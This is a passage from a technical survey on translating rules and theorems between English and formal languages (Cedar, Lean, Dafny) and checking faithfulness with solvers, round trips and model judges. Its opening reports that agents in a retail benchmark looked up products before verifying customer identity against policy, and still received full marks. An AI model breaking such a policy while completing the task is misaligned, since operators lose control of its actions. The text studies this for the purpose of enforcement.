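Checking whether agents complete their tasks is much better at catching rules that are too strong than rules that are too weak, because an agent can break a policy and still finish the job. Palumbo and colleagues audited 1,368 trials of the same benchmark's retail tasks, all run without enforcement. In 17 trials, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those trials received full marks.

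### 607 policies that all compiled

Zheng and colleagues took 607 policies from the instruction files in their survey, choosing those that an operating system could enforce, such as bans on deleting certain files. A coding agent running GPT-5.5 read each policy and the project it belonged to, then wrote a rule in a small language designed for the purpose. All but two of the rules compiled on the first attempt, and those two compiled on the second. Translation cost about three cents per policy.

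Two model-based agents checked the meaning of all the rules against the policies, and people reviewed 100 rules chosen at random. Zheng and colleagues give a firm figure only for compiling and no result for either check, so the study doesn't show how many of the 607 rules are faithful.

One of their published rules shows how much a compiled rule can leave open. The policy is to run the tests before committing code. The rule blocks a commit unless the tests have passed since the agent last changed a file ending in ".go", the extension for the programming language Go. This is more careful than the English, which doesn't say that the tests have to pass or be rerun after an edit. But, perhaps without anyone noticing, the rule also lets an earlier test run count after the agent changes a configuration file that the program depends on.

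The language permits actions by default, since its rules can only block an action, kill the process responsible or send the agent a message. About 66% of the generated clauses only send a message. That is suitable for an instruction such as "regenerate the code after changing the schema", but it would be too weak for a prohibition because the action still goes ahead.

A separate test on 38 of the policies gives indirect evidence about meaning. Another agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote new rules for these policies without seeing the test cases. The cases were 114 runs that broke a policy and 76 that complied. The rules detected 77.2% of the violations but also led to wrongful interventions in 18 of the 76 compliant runs. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of those to rules that were too broad. A model judged the outcomes, and people agreed with it on every judgment they reviewed, including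 50 picked at random.

Rules that were too narrow accounted for many of the missed violations. Some others were unrelated to translation, because the score also depended on whether the agent corrected itself after a warning. The researchers showed the translating agent the evidence from the 28 violations that had ended badly and let it revise each rule once. The revised rules handled 26 of the 28, but these were the same cases that had prompted the revision.

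## Translating formal constraints back into English

An administrator who can't read Cedar or Datalog needs the rules explained in English, and a model can do this in seconds. This direction looks easier than translating into logic. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) gives the usual reason: explicit rules define a formal language completely, while ordinary language has no clear limits. The model doesn't have to guess what the source means, and it can word the same rule correctly in many ways.

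But that freedom also removes a safeguard. When a model writes Lean or Cedar, a compiler rejects at least some of its mistakes, whereas English has no such check. A paraphrase that drops a condition reads as smoothly as one that keeps it, so nearly every error in this direction is a silent shift in meaning.

### Codex and 38 theorems

An early test seemed to confirm that informalization is easier. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had Codex, a model trained on computer code, translate 38 theorems, lemmas and definitions into English. An expert in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, chose them. The researchers found 36 of the translations reasonably coherent and 29 (76%) "more-or-less correct". In the other direction, Codex had formalized only 38 of 150 competition problems perfectly (25%). They concluded that the model was better at informalizing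 advanced mathematics than at formalizing it.

The two percentages cover different statements, which were judged by different standards. A formalization had to be perfect, but for the English, the researchers assumed that a reader would supply obvious context and correct obvious slips. They accepted a rendering that puts two points in the same connected part of the plane, although the theorem needs them in the same connected part of what remains after removing a curve. The whole plane is connected, so any two points meet the condition as written. But they counted it as a major error when Codex stated the central limit theorem without the assumption that all the variables have the same distribution.

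Some of the 38 renderings show how much work the tolerant reader has to do:

| Isabelle source | Codex's English | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 1/(n+1)² for n = 0, 1, 2, … gives π²/6 | Starts the sum at 1 | The first term is gone, so the real total is about 0.645, not 1.645 |
| A product of spaces is compact exactly when it is empty or every factor is compact | If every factor is compact, so is the product | One direction and the exception are gone |
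| A set is open exactly when it belongs to the topology generated by B | A set is open exactly when it belongs to B | Wrongly excludes many open sets, such as most unions of sets in B |
| Mean value theorem, for a function with a derivative at every point from a to b, ends included | Requires a derivative only strictly between a and b | False for a function that is 0 everywhere except for a jump to 1 at b |

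A mathematician who already knows these theorems may correct errors in the English translation without noticing. Someone reading a paraphrase of a policy that a colleague wrote last week can't do this if the paraphrase is their only information about what the policy permits.

### Explaining 587 policies and rebuilding them

Vatsa and colleagues, whose work on cloud policies came up in the previous section, ran a stricter test in which a solver did the comparing. They used 587 access policies for Amazon's cloud service, AWS (an earlier version of their paper counts 580). Of these, 41 were policies that people had posted on user forums, and the rest were altered copies of them. A big advantage of starting from the formal text is that the original policy serves as the correct answer, which isn't available when starting from English.

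For each policy and each model, the experiment went as follows:

1. The model explained the policy in English. The prompt asked for enough detail for another person or model to rebuild an equivalent policy.
2. The same model, in a fresh context, wrote a new policy from that explanation alone.
3. The model explained the new policy.
4. A solver looked for a request that one policy allows and the other refuses. If no such request exists in either direction, the policies are equivalent.
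5. A separate program scored how similar the two explanations were.
6. The model also read the original policy and predicted the decision on 20 requests, half of which the policy allows.

These are the results for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer:

| Measure | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two explanations | 90.7 | 96.0 |
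| Rebuilt policy equivalent to the original | 36.0 | 93.7 |
| Access decisions predicted correctly | 59.1 | 67.9 |

Models without this kind of reasoning correctly rebuilt between 15.4% and 45.8% of policies. For the reasoning models, Vatsa and colleagues also report a range of 86.4% to 93.7%, which conflicts with the 36.0% in the table. They single out Claude for poor equivalence despite consistent explanations, so the 36.0% is almost certainly Claude's score, which the narrower range leaves out. Grok 3 had the best score on all three measures.

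The predictions are worse than the scores suggest, because guessing would get half of them right. A model that always predicted correctly for a share k of the requests and guessed on the rest would score k + (1 − k)/2 on average. Grok 3's 67.9% corresponds to k ≈ 0.36, and the lowest score to k ≈ 0.18.

The model rebuilt 93.7% of the policies but did badly at predicting decisions on individual requests, probably because rebuilding is mostly copying. If the explanation lists every action, file name and condition in order, the model can write them back into a policy without working out how they interact. To predict a decision, it has to work out whether a wildcard covers a particular file and whether another rule forbids what this one allows. A reviewer needs to know the same things, so an explanation can pass the rebuilding test and still be almost as hard to use as the policy.

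The models date from around 2025, and current ones would surely score higher. The differences between scores on the three measures are more informative than the scores themselves.

### Why similar wording is weak evidence

The program that scored the explanations turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and compares the directions of the two vectors u and v:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

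The score is 1 when they point the same way. A crude version, in which each number counts how often a word occurs, shows the problem. Take these two rules:

- The agent may delete a record only if a supervisor has approved it.
- The agent may delete a record unless a supervisor has approved it.

The sentences share almost all their words, and the formula gives 13 ÷ √(15 × 14), or about 0.90, but the second rule permits the deletions that the first forbids. The program in the study uses more than word counts, but it still measures overall similarity, and one small word in a long explanation can decide who gets access.

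Even a better similarity score would compare the two explanations only with each other, not with the policies they describe. Suppose the first explanation leaves out the ban on deleting records under legal hold. The model then rebuilds a policy without the ban and describes that policy accurately. The two explanations match almost perfectly because the model followed the first one faithfully, including its error. Claude's results are consistent with this pattern, though the study doesn't establish the cause. Vatsa and colleagues conclude that consistent explanation and correct reconstruction are largely independent abilities.

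### Why a failed rebuild doesn't identify the faulty step

The rebuilt policy depends on two translations, and either can go wrong. With the deletion rule, the possibilities include these:

| Explanation | Rebuilt rule | Solver's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps "supervisor" | Keeps it | Equivalent |
| Drops "supervisor" | Follows the explanation | Different |
| Keeps "supervisor" | Drops it | Different |
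| Drops "supervisor" | Puts it back as a guess | Equivalent |

In the third row, the explanation was faithful. In the last row, the explanation would have misled a reader, but the result counts as a success. If errors never cancelled out in this way, the share of faithful explanations would be at least as high as the rate of equivalence. A model that rebuilt 45.8% of policies correctly could then have explained anywhere from 45.8% to all of them faithfully.

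*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) addresses a similar problem by treating each translation as a separate stage, so a repair can target the stage where the error arose. Its round trip starts from English rather than from a formal text. The next section covers using this kind of round trip to detect errors.

A round trip can also return different text without any error. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) points out that both translations can vary from run to run, so the returned formula may differ from the original. The AWS experiment allowed for this by using a solver to compare what the policies permit rather than how they are written.

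In Vatsa and colleagues' experiment, the model predicted the decisions from the policy itself. None of their three measures compares an explanation directly with the policy it explains. A more direct test would give a reader only the explanation, ask the reader to predict the policy's decisions on the 20 requests, and compare those predictions with the real decisions.

### Round trips through four proof assistants

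Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *ITPEVAL*, ran round trips on 100 competition problems with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model wrote each problem in four proof assistants, summarized the four versions in English, and then formalized its own summary. This table pools the results from all five models:

| Proof assistant | First version accepted (%) | Second version accepted (%) | Both accepted (count) |
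|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 36 |
| Isabelle | 8.6 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Rocq | 32.7 | 31.7 | 101 |
| HOL Light | 31.3 | 32.4 | 103 |

"Accepted" means only that the file was well formed, so the table doesn't show how often the meaning was preserved. The totals for first and second versions can also be similar even when many individual results changed. Rocq accepted 146 second versions, but it had rejected the first version in 45 of those cases.

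A simpler run used only Lean. Out of 500 attempts, Lean accepted 24 first versions and 39 second versions, so at least 15 times a model described Lean code that didn't compile and then wrote valid code from its own description. This is convenient for a mathematician but worrying for a reviewer, because an English description of broken formal text can apparently be clear enough to formalize.

The prompts may have encouraged this. The Lean prompt asked for a "concise" statement, whereas Vatsa and colleagues asked for a complete one. The prompt for all four systems also stated that the four versions described the same theorem, which could have led the model to leave out any disagreement between them.

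In one worked example, someone who read only the English couldn't have told whether the variables were natural or real numbers. The problem gives several logarithms of a number w and asks for another. The benchmark's own Lean version restricts the variables to natural numbers, while Claude's version allows real numbers, both before and after the round trip. Wu, George and Anandkumar call the result "strictly weaker", although a theorem about real numbers covers more cases than the same theorem about natural numbers. The English problem never mentions whole numbers, so arguably Claude's version was faithful to it and the benchmark's was too narrow.

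The researchers did compare meanings in a separate test that involved no English. Of 322 accepted translations from other proof assistants into Lean, their program proved 174 (54.0%) equivalent to the reference, and some of the others may be equivalent too.

### How a paraphrase misleads a reader

Suppose the office with the deletion rule has this Cedar policy:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
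  when { context.approved };
permit (principal in Group::"admin_agents", action, resource);
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
  when { resource.legal_hold };
```

An agent may delete a record that isn't under legal hold if the request is marked as approved or the agent belongs to the administrators' group. The policy depends on three yes/no facts and permits deletion in three of their eight combinations.

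A model might paraphrase the policy as "Agents may delete a record only with approval, and never one under legal hold," omitting the exception that lets administrators' agents delete records without approval. A reviewer who wants the rule as paraphrased will then approve a policy that allows those deletions.

Another paraphrase might omit the legal hold instead. The policy then sounds looser than it is, so the reviewer will probably object, and someone will recheck the rules. Errors that make a constraint sound stricter than it is are more dangerous, because the reviewer has no reason to object.

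A model can turn "only if" into "if" in two ways. When it explains the first-order formula, it can reverse the arrow and write "If a supervisor has approved it, the agent may delete the record." When it explains the Cedar policy line by line, it can describe the first permit rule accurately with "if" and still miss the "only," because that comes from default deny and no line of the policy states it.

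AWS policies can include an especially confusing kind of rule, which denies access to everything *except* a list of files. Vatsa and colleagues use the example of a musician who wants to make certain songs and lyrics public and protect the rest. The rule exempts the listed files from the denial but doesn't grant access to them. Since AWS also refuses requests by default, a separate rule has to grant that access. A reader given the plausible but wrong summary "This rule allows access to the songs" wouldn't know to look for that second rule.

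Names cause the most convincing errors. The Cedar policy checks a field called "approved", which another program fills in. A model may explain this as "a supervisor has approved the deletion", perhaps because a comment in the file mentions supervisors. If the other program accepts anyone's approval, the explanation matches the policy author's intent, but nothing checks that the approver is a supervisor. Palumbo and colleagues' blind back-translation hides the original requirement from the model, which removes one source of such errors but leaves the suggestive names in place.

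### Using a grammar instead of a model

A program can also translate logic into English by fixed rules. Each construct in the formal language has a rule that builds an English phrase from the phrases for its parts. For the deletion rule, a simple set might be:

| Formal construct | English phrase |
|---|---|
| ∀d (P → Q) | for every d, if P, then Q |
| ∃x P | there is an x such that P |
| P ∧ Q | P and Q |
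| Deletion(d) | d is a deletion |
| Approval(x) | x is an approval |
| BySupervisor(x) | x came from a supervisor |
| SameRecord(x, d) | x and d concern the same record |
| Before(x, d) | x came before d |

The program prints "For every d, if d is a deletion, then there is an x such that x is an approval and x came from a supervisor and x and d concern the same record and x came before d." No condition can go missing, because the rule for "and" always prints both sides. The program also can't copy words from comments, and it always gives the same output for the same input. A wrong rule is wrong every time, so an expert can check each rule once and fix any error permanently.

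Ranta quotes three common objections to such tools: the output is rigid and unnatural (as in the example), the tools are hard to build, and each formal language needs its own. He notes that the output of earlier systems became hard to read as statements and proofs grew more complex. He attempts to meet all three objections with his project, Informath.

To avoid building a separate tool for each language, Informath first converts Lean, Rocq or Agda into Dedukti, a very simple formal language that serves as a common hub. It then converts Dedukti into a tree of grammatical functions, written in a system called Grammatical Framework. One function in the tree might combine an adjective with an expression. The English rule for that function is:

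```
lin AdjProp adj exp = exp ++ "is" ++ adj
```

Here ++ joins pieces of text, so "even" and "x" give "x is even". This rule cannot produce "x and y are even", so a fuller version records whether the expression is singular or plural and picks "is" or "are". French also needs gender, and German needs case, but the tree stays the same for every language. A shared library already contains the basic grammar of around 40 languages, which saves most of the work that discouraged people from building these tools.

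Ranta considers fluency the hardest of the three goals and calls it a "genuine research problem". In his sample theorem, the formal text states separately that a is odd and that c is odd, and Informath merges the two into "a and c are odd". It also moves a quantifier to the end of its sentence, as a mathematician might, writing that an expression is even "for all integers b". With such rules, the deletion rule could become "Every deletion has an earlier approval from a supervisor for the same record." But one short theorem can't show whether a long policy would stay readable, and Ranta says the work has made him revise the idea that informalization is easy.

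Someone still has to write the dictionary. If it translates BySupervisor(x) as "x came from a supervisor", the program will print those words even if the database records something else.

### Ambiguity in a correct rendering

One English sentence can correctly render two different formulas. "There is a supervisor's approval for every deletion" fits the deletion rule, in which each deletion has its own approval. It also fits the formula with the quantifiers swapped, in which a single approval covers all deletions. Moving a quantifier to the end helped Ranta's theorem read naturally, but here it would hide the difference between the two formulas.

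Combining "and" with "or" causes the same problem. Suppose a deletion needs the consent of "a supervisor and a manager or a director". Five of the eight possible combinations of consent are enough if a director can consent alone, but only three are if a supervisor always has to agree. Formal notation uses brackets to show which reading is meant, while English often has only a comma or a pause.

In "the agent deletes nothing until a supervisor approves", the word "until" could stand for either of two temporal logic operators: "weak until", which the first section's formula uses, or ordinary "until". Ordinary "until" requires the approval to come eventually, so never getting an approval would violate the rule. Most English speakers probably wouldn't think to ask which was meant.

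Vague nouns can also cover different sets of files. Vatsa and colleagues describe a request for developers to have read access to "project files". A model might turn this into a rule for everything whose name starts with "project-" when the user meant only the folder "project-data". "Developers can read project files" would be a fair description of either rule.

A rule-based system can check its English for structural ambiguity by parsing it. Grammatical Framework can turn its rules for writing sentences into rules for parsing them, so a program could parse each sentence it writes and count the possible trees. If there were more than one, it could add "either", repeat a noun or fall back on the stilted version. This check would catch the ambiguity in the supervisor, manager and director example, provided that the grammar covers both readings. It wouldn't catch the problem with "project files",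 which has only one tree but doesn't identify the folder.

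## Checking a translation by machine without a correct answer to compare

A new translation is fairly easy to check if you have a reference formalization, or a correct program and a set of faulty ones. Most people who ask a model to translate a rule have only the English text and the formula. Several methods can work from little more than those two texts, ranging from a solver query that takes under a second to procedures that use dozens of model calls on one statement.

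### Contradictions and idle conditions

The easiest checks use only the formula. A solver can test whether anything satisfies it, and also whether anything violates it, because a rule that nothing violates doesn't forbid anything.

A test for contradictions can miss one if it only checks whether some log satisfies the formula. Suppose a version of the deletion rule requires a single approval to come both before and after the deletion. No deletion can meet that condition, but the solver will still find that a log with no deletions satisfies the formula, because the formula begins "for every deletion". Testing whether the formula allows any log that contains a deletion reveals the contradiction, since no such log exists.

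Temporal logic has the same problem. The formula □(approve → ◇delete) holds in any system where nobody can approve anything. Engineers call such a result vacuous, and they detect it by replacing part of the formula and running the verifier again. If the result stays the same whatever they substitute, that part did not affect it. This also works on policies. If a rule accepts approval from "a supervisor or a member of staff", and every supervisor is a member of staff, then deleting "a supervisor" changes nothing, and the author probably meant something else.

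None of these checks use the English, so a deletion rule that has lost the word "supervisor" passes them all.

### Showing a model both texts

The simplest check that uses the English is a single call to a language model acting as a judge, which reads the requirement and the formula and decides whether they match. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *claimcheck*, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Dafny contracts. The judge rejected 20% of the faithful contracts. It also missed a quarter of the mismatches in which the error was in the English requirement rather than the contract.

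The developers of claimcheck suspect that seeing the requirement biases the judge. A model that has read a request for a sorted list may interpret a contract as guaranteeing sorting even when a clause is missing. An instruction to guard against this bias may not work, so claimcheck withholds the requirement from the model that reads the contract.

### claimcheck: describe first, then compare

The tool makes two model calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 first describes the formal text in English without access to the requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares that description with the requirement, without access to the formal text.

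In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the contract specifies that the result equals a[0..a.Length − 1], which removes the last element instead. According to the blind description, the result contains all elements except the last, which obviously conflicts with the requirement.

To test the tool, the researchers assembled 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal text. In 362 pairs, the formal text is a Dafny contract for a textbook program. In the rest, it is a problem statement from the Putnam mathematics competition, written in Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) or Rocq (656). To make unfaithful pairs, the researchers took altered contracts and requirements from an existing collection and changed the mathematical statements by fixed rules, such as negating them or turning "every" into "some". All 182 unfaithful Dafny contracts still pass verification.

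In almost a third of the pairs (1,029), the researchers rewrote a faithful statement without changing its meaning, for instance by turning P into "not not P" or "true and P". Benchmarks of this kind usually contrast original statements with edited ones, so a judge can score well just by detecting edits. That strategy fails here on most of the faithful half. The researchers used Dafny and Lean to prove that each rewrite in those languages was equivalent to its original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used only rewrites that are valid for any statement.

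Each score in the table is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of unfaithful pairs flagged, so random guessing would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call with both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same call with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
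| claimcheck, with the formal text also shown to the judge | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |

The tool scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain call. Part of that gain came from the list, which claimcheck's judge also has. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison, and there the gain was 4.2 to 6.0 points. Giving the judge the formal text as well made it worse, mainly because it then rejected more of the faithful statements.

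Another variation tested the reason for hiding the requirement from the first model. When the researchers showed it the requirement, the score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The share of unfaithful pairs flagged fell more, by 6.0 to 8.8 points, but the share of faithful pairs accepted held steady or rose, which kept the average from falling as far. This is what one would expect if the descriptions had drifted towards the requirement.

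The benefit depends heavily on the judge. Compared with a plain call, the two steps added between 18.6 and 25.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, and between 6.2 and 27.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a plain call. The two steps added at most 3.9 points, which put it within a point of its score in a single call with the list. The judge also had the formal text in these runs, so the fully blind version might have done slightly better. Still, one plain call to Gemini beat claimcheck with Sonnet in three of the four languages. If the budget allows, a stronger judge is probably worth trying before adding a second step.

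Amster and colleagues also point to a contrary result. *Mathesis* (2025) compared back-translation with a direct judge on Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled, using DeepSeek-V3 throughout. Back-translation did worse, with an F1 of 0.65 against 0.85. The direct judge had 100% recall and 73% precision. If those figures count faithful statements as positives, it approved every faithful statement, but 27% of the statements it approved were unfaithful. When most statements are faithful, F1 favours a judge that tends to approve them. The comparison also used errors the models had made themselves, an older model, and a back-translation check that scored how similar the two English texts were. LeanScorer, the scorer introduced in *Mathesis*, did better than both, with an F1 of 0.92.

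### What the scores mean for a thousand contracts

On Dafny, claimcheck flagged 94.5% of the unfaithful contracts and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones. At these rates, if a team ran it on 1,000 contracts, 250 of them unfaithful, it would flag about 236 of the unfaithful contracts and accept the other 14. It would also accept about 688 of the 750 faithful contracts and wrongly flag the other 62. In total, 14 of the 702 accepted contracts would be unfaithful, and 79% of the flags would be correct.

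The same calculation for Lean, with the same share of unfaithful statements, shows a trade-off that the average score hides:

| Checker | Unfaithful but accepted | Faithful but flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, claimcheck | 14 | 62 | 79% |
| Dafny, one call with the list | 19 | 108 | 68% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 29 | 95 | 70% |
| Lean, one call with the list | 10 | 221 | 52% |

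On Lean, claimcheck scores higher than the single call and avoids 126 false alarms, but it lets through almost three times as many unfaithful statements. A mathematician with thousands of statements to sort might accept that tradeoff, but someone about to enforce a rule on a live database probably shouldn't.

As with the judges of Lean statements earlier, flags become less reliable as translators improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 contracts were unfaithful, about 9 of claimcheck's 92 flags would be correct. A reviewer who has dismissed 30 false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next flag. The 908 accepted contracts would still be very reliable, with about a 43% chance that at least one is unfaithful.

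### A round trip with a solver at the end

A solver can compare two formulas exactly, but it can't compare a formula with English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, therefore generates a second formula to compare with the first. A model formalizes a legal rule, describes the formula in English, and then formalizes that description in a separate call without access to the original rule. The solver Z3 looks for a case where the two formulas give different results. Each body of law has one fixed vocabulary, so the formulas can't differ merely because the model invented different predicates.

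If the formulas disagree, a model reads all four texts, identifies the first step that went wrong and explains the fault. The system then redoes that step and every later one, for up to three rounds. The method was tested on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law.

| Rules | Translator | Formulas agree at first (%) | Agree after repair (%) | Agree after repair, with Claude diagnosing (%) |
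|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

GPT-5.2 diagnosed faults poorly because it nearly always placed the fault in the first step. The prompt told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers removed that instruction, the share of first-round diagnoses that placed the fault in the first step fell from 84% to 9% on the traffic rules.

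The deletion rule shows what the round trip can miss:

1. The original rule requires a supervisor's approval.
2. The first formula omits "supervisor".
3. The description says, accurately, that someone must have approved the deletion beforehand.
4. The second formula, accurately again, requires anyone's approval.

Z3 proves the two formulas equivalent, and the rule passes. The error survives because every later step is faithful and nothing in the main loop refers to the original English after the first step. claimcheck compares the description with the requirement, so it might catch the missing word, though it relies on a model's judgment rather than a proof. The round trip has already produced the description, so the comparison takes only one more call.

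Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary only for the whole round trip to have preserved the meaning, because the first formula can be right even if a later step is wrong. One of the researchers read 25 of the first formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 11 whose round trips had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had a minor fault. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and 1 had a minor fault. With one reader and 25 rules, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the first formula is often faithful even when the round trip fails.

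The researchers also had a small language model compare each original rule with its description. Before any repairs, it marked the two as unrelated or contradictory for 15.1% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 24.1% of the others. When each translator diagnosed its own errors, repair raised the number of rules whose formulas agreed from 258 to 378, and the marked share of these was still 15.1%. Counting every repair method they tried, it was about 16%. This suggests that the repairs didn't reach agreement by corrupting both formulas in the same way. But the small model relies too much on shared words, and legal prose shares few words with a description built from predicate names.

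No repair method could fix 26 of the rules. One cause was that the description tended to restate an exception as a positive rule, and the next formula then inverted the exception's meaning.

### Clause by clause

Breaking both texts into clauses can also sharpen the comparison. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that does this for conditions on Java methods. A model writes five candidate formulas. Another model call describes each formula in English, and a judge checks that every clause of the requirement has a counterpart in the description, and vice versa. A missing clause suggests that the formula is too weak, and an extra clause often means that it is too strong. The judge gives a score from −1 to 1, and Monty averages eight scores for each candidate and drops those below 0.6. It also runs the code on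 random inputs to see which candidates hold.

One example requires that, after an element is inserted into a list at a valid index, the list holds it at that index. A candidate that required the index to be less than the list's length scored 0.525 because it excluded insertions at the end of the list. Another candidate scored a perfect 1.0 but crashed when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for "no object". Random testing found the crash, which the judge couldn't have caught because "equals the inserted element" describes both the safe formula and the one that crashes.

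On the main set of 416 conditions, a single attempt by the small model Qwen2.5-Coder was right 75.0% of the time, while 91.6% of the formulas Monty returned were right. Most of the benefit came from withholding incorrect formulas, since Monty can decline to answer and the number of correct formulas rose only from 312 to 315. On a smaller set, precision rose from 88.5% to 95.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 90.6% to 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

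The clause check itself contributes less than these figures suggest. Given a random correct candidate and a random incorrect one, it scored the correct one higher with probability 0.659, compared with 0.622 for a direct judge and 0.610 for a simple back-translation. Guessing would give 0.5. Much of Monty's precision probably comes from running the code.

Monty did badly on 66 conditions that were deliberately wrong about the code, for which a faithful translation must also be wrong about the code. With Qwen2.5-Coder, only 5 of the 22 formulas it returned were correct translations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards conditions that look valid. The specialised Lean translators similarly tend to correct false steps silently.

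### When models make the same mistakes

All these methods treat agreement between two formulas, two descriptions or repeated verdicts as evidence that a translation is correct. That evidence is much weaker if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on judges that choose the better of two answers to a question. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

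n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The researchers made ten judges from five small open models by giving each model two styles of prompt. The correlation between these judges' errors (ρ) was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their ρ was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.6% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in 4.8% of cases, so the second judge catches less than half of the first one's errors.

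Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between strong judges from different companies (0.42) as between Google's own (0.40). A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" and finds that they make largely the same errors. Mixing strong and weak judges did make the errors more independent. On one of the two datasets, the mixture also gave the best majority vote (71.3% correct), but on the other, GPT, Claude and Grok did better by themselves (93.3% against 91.5%).

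None of these three studies involved formal constraints, but Dai and colleagues measured shared errors in formulas. In their task about where a list goes down, described in the first section, the wrong formula that always allows −1 came up in 8 of 30 attempts and a correct one in only 5, so a vote would have picked the wrong one.

Their remedy is to make the model write the formula in two artificial languages whose structures don't match, which they call contrapuntal languages. For each task, the procedure is:

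1. The model writes ten ordinary formulas, some of them probably wrong.
2. A program cuts these formulas into fragments and turns the fragments into the building blocks of two new languages. A solver picks the cuts so that both languages can express all ten formulas, but never with the same structure.
3. The model formalizes the English ten times in each language.
4. The program accepts a formula only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

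The rule "if deleted, then approved" might take two blocks in one language ("if deleted, then …" and "approved") and three in another ("if … then …", "deleted" and "approved"), so the model can't reuse the same pattern. The hope is that building the rule in two different ways makes the model less likely to repeat a mistake.

Dai and colleagues tested this on two sets of programming tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and two settings of Qwen3.6-Flash. They counted a formula as correct if it allowed the known outputs and rejected the outputs of every faulty program. The ranges cover the three model settings.

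| Method | Accepted formulas that are correct, easier tasks (%) | The same, harder tasks (%) | Easier tasks with an accepted formula (%) | Harder tasks with an accepted formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 28.3–76.0 | 11.1–42.7 | 64.6 | 52.0 |
| Voting | 41.7–69.9 | 27.7–60.8 | 73.3 | 48.8 |
| Contrapuntal languages | 52.3–81.3 | 50.4–68.7 | 29.8 | 8.8 |

The accepted formulas were more often correct, but the method accepted nothing for most tasks, including more than 90% of the harder ones. That may be the right outcome, because the initial attempts contained a correct formula for only 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones. The other two methods must therefore have accepted wrong formulas for many tasks.

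Even so, between a fifth and a half of the formulas that passed were wrong. Shared errors were less common across two languages than within one. On the easier tasks, two wrong formulas had the same meaning 25.2% of the time within one language and 21.9% across two. On the harder tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The formulas in both languages come from the same ten attempts, and most of the false acceptances occurred when none of the ten was correct.

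Disagreement between the languages can also reveal a case that the requirement doesn't cover. One task asks whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word, but doesn't say what should happen if one of the words is empty. For that case, all ten formulas in one language required the answer "yes", while eight of ten in the other required "no". A vote within either language alone would have looked decisive and hidden the gap.

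### Testing a statement by its consequences

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) checks a Lean statement by testing which statements it implies and which imply it. A model reads the English, writes test statements called probes, and predicts how each should relate to a faithful translation. A prover then tests whether those relations hold for the actual translation. The pattern of results is the translation's "provability fingerprint".

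For the deletion rule, one probe might be "no deletion goes through on an intern's approval alone", which should follow from the rule but not from a version without "supervisor". Another might be "every deletion has earlier approvals from two supervisors for that record", which should imply the rule. It wouldn't imply a version that required a director's approval, so it would expose a rule that is too strong. Implication needs to be tested in both directions because a rule that is too strong still implies everything the correct rule does. When the researchers tested only what follows from each translation, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.80.

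They aim the probes at four kinds of error: swapped quantifiers, missing assumptions, wrong conclusions and changed types. If a random probe exposes a given error with probability α, then the chance of missing it with k probes is at most δ when:

k ≥ (1/α) × ln(1/δ)

Changed types are the hardest to expose, with α of about 0.31. Keeping the chance of a miss to 1% takes about 15 probes (ln(100) ÷ 0.31). But this assumes that the prover settles every question, and in the tests it failed on about 7% of those it should have been able to prove. Correcting for this adds 0.07 to the bound for every probe, which gives 0.01 + 15 × 0.07 = 1.06. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing here, and the method has to be judged on its results.

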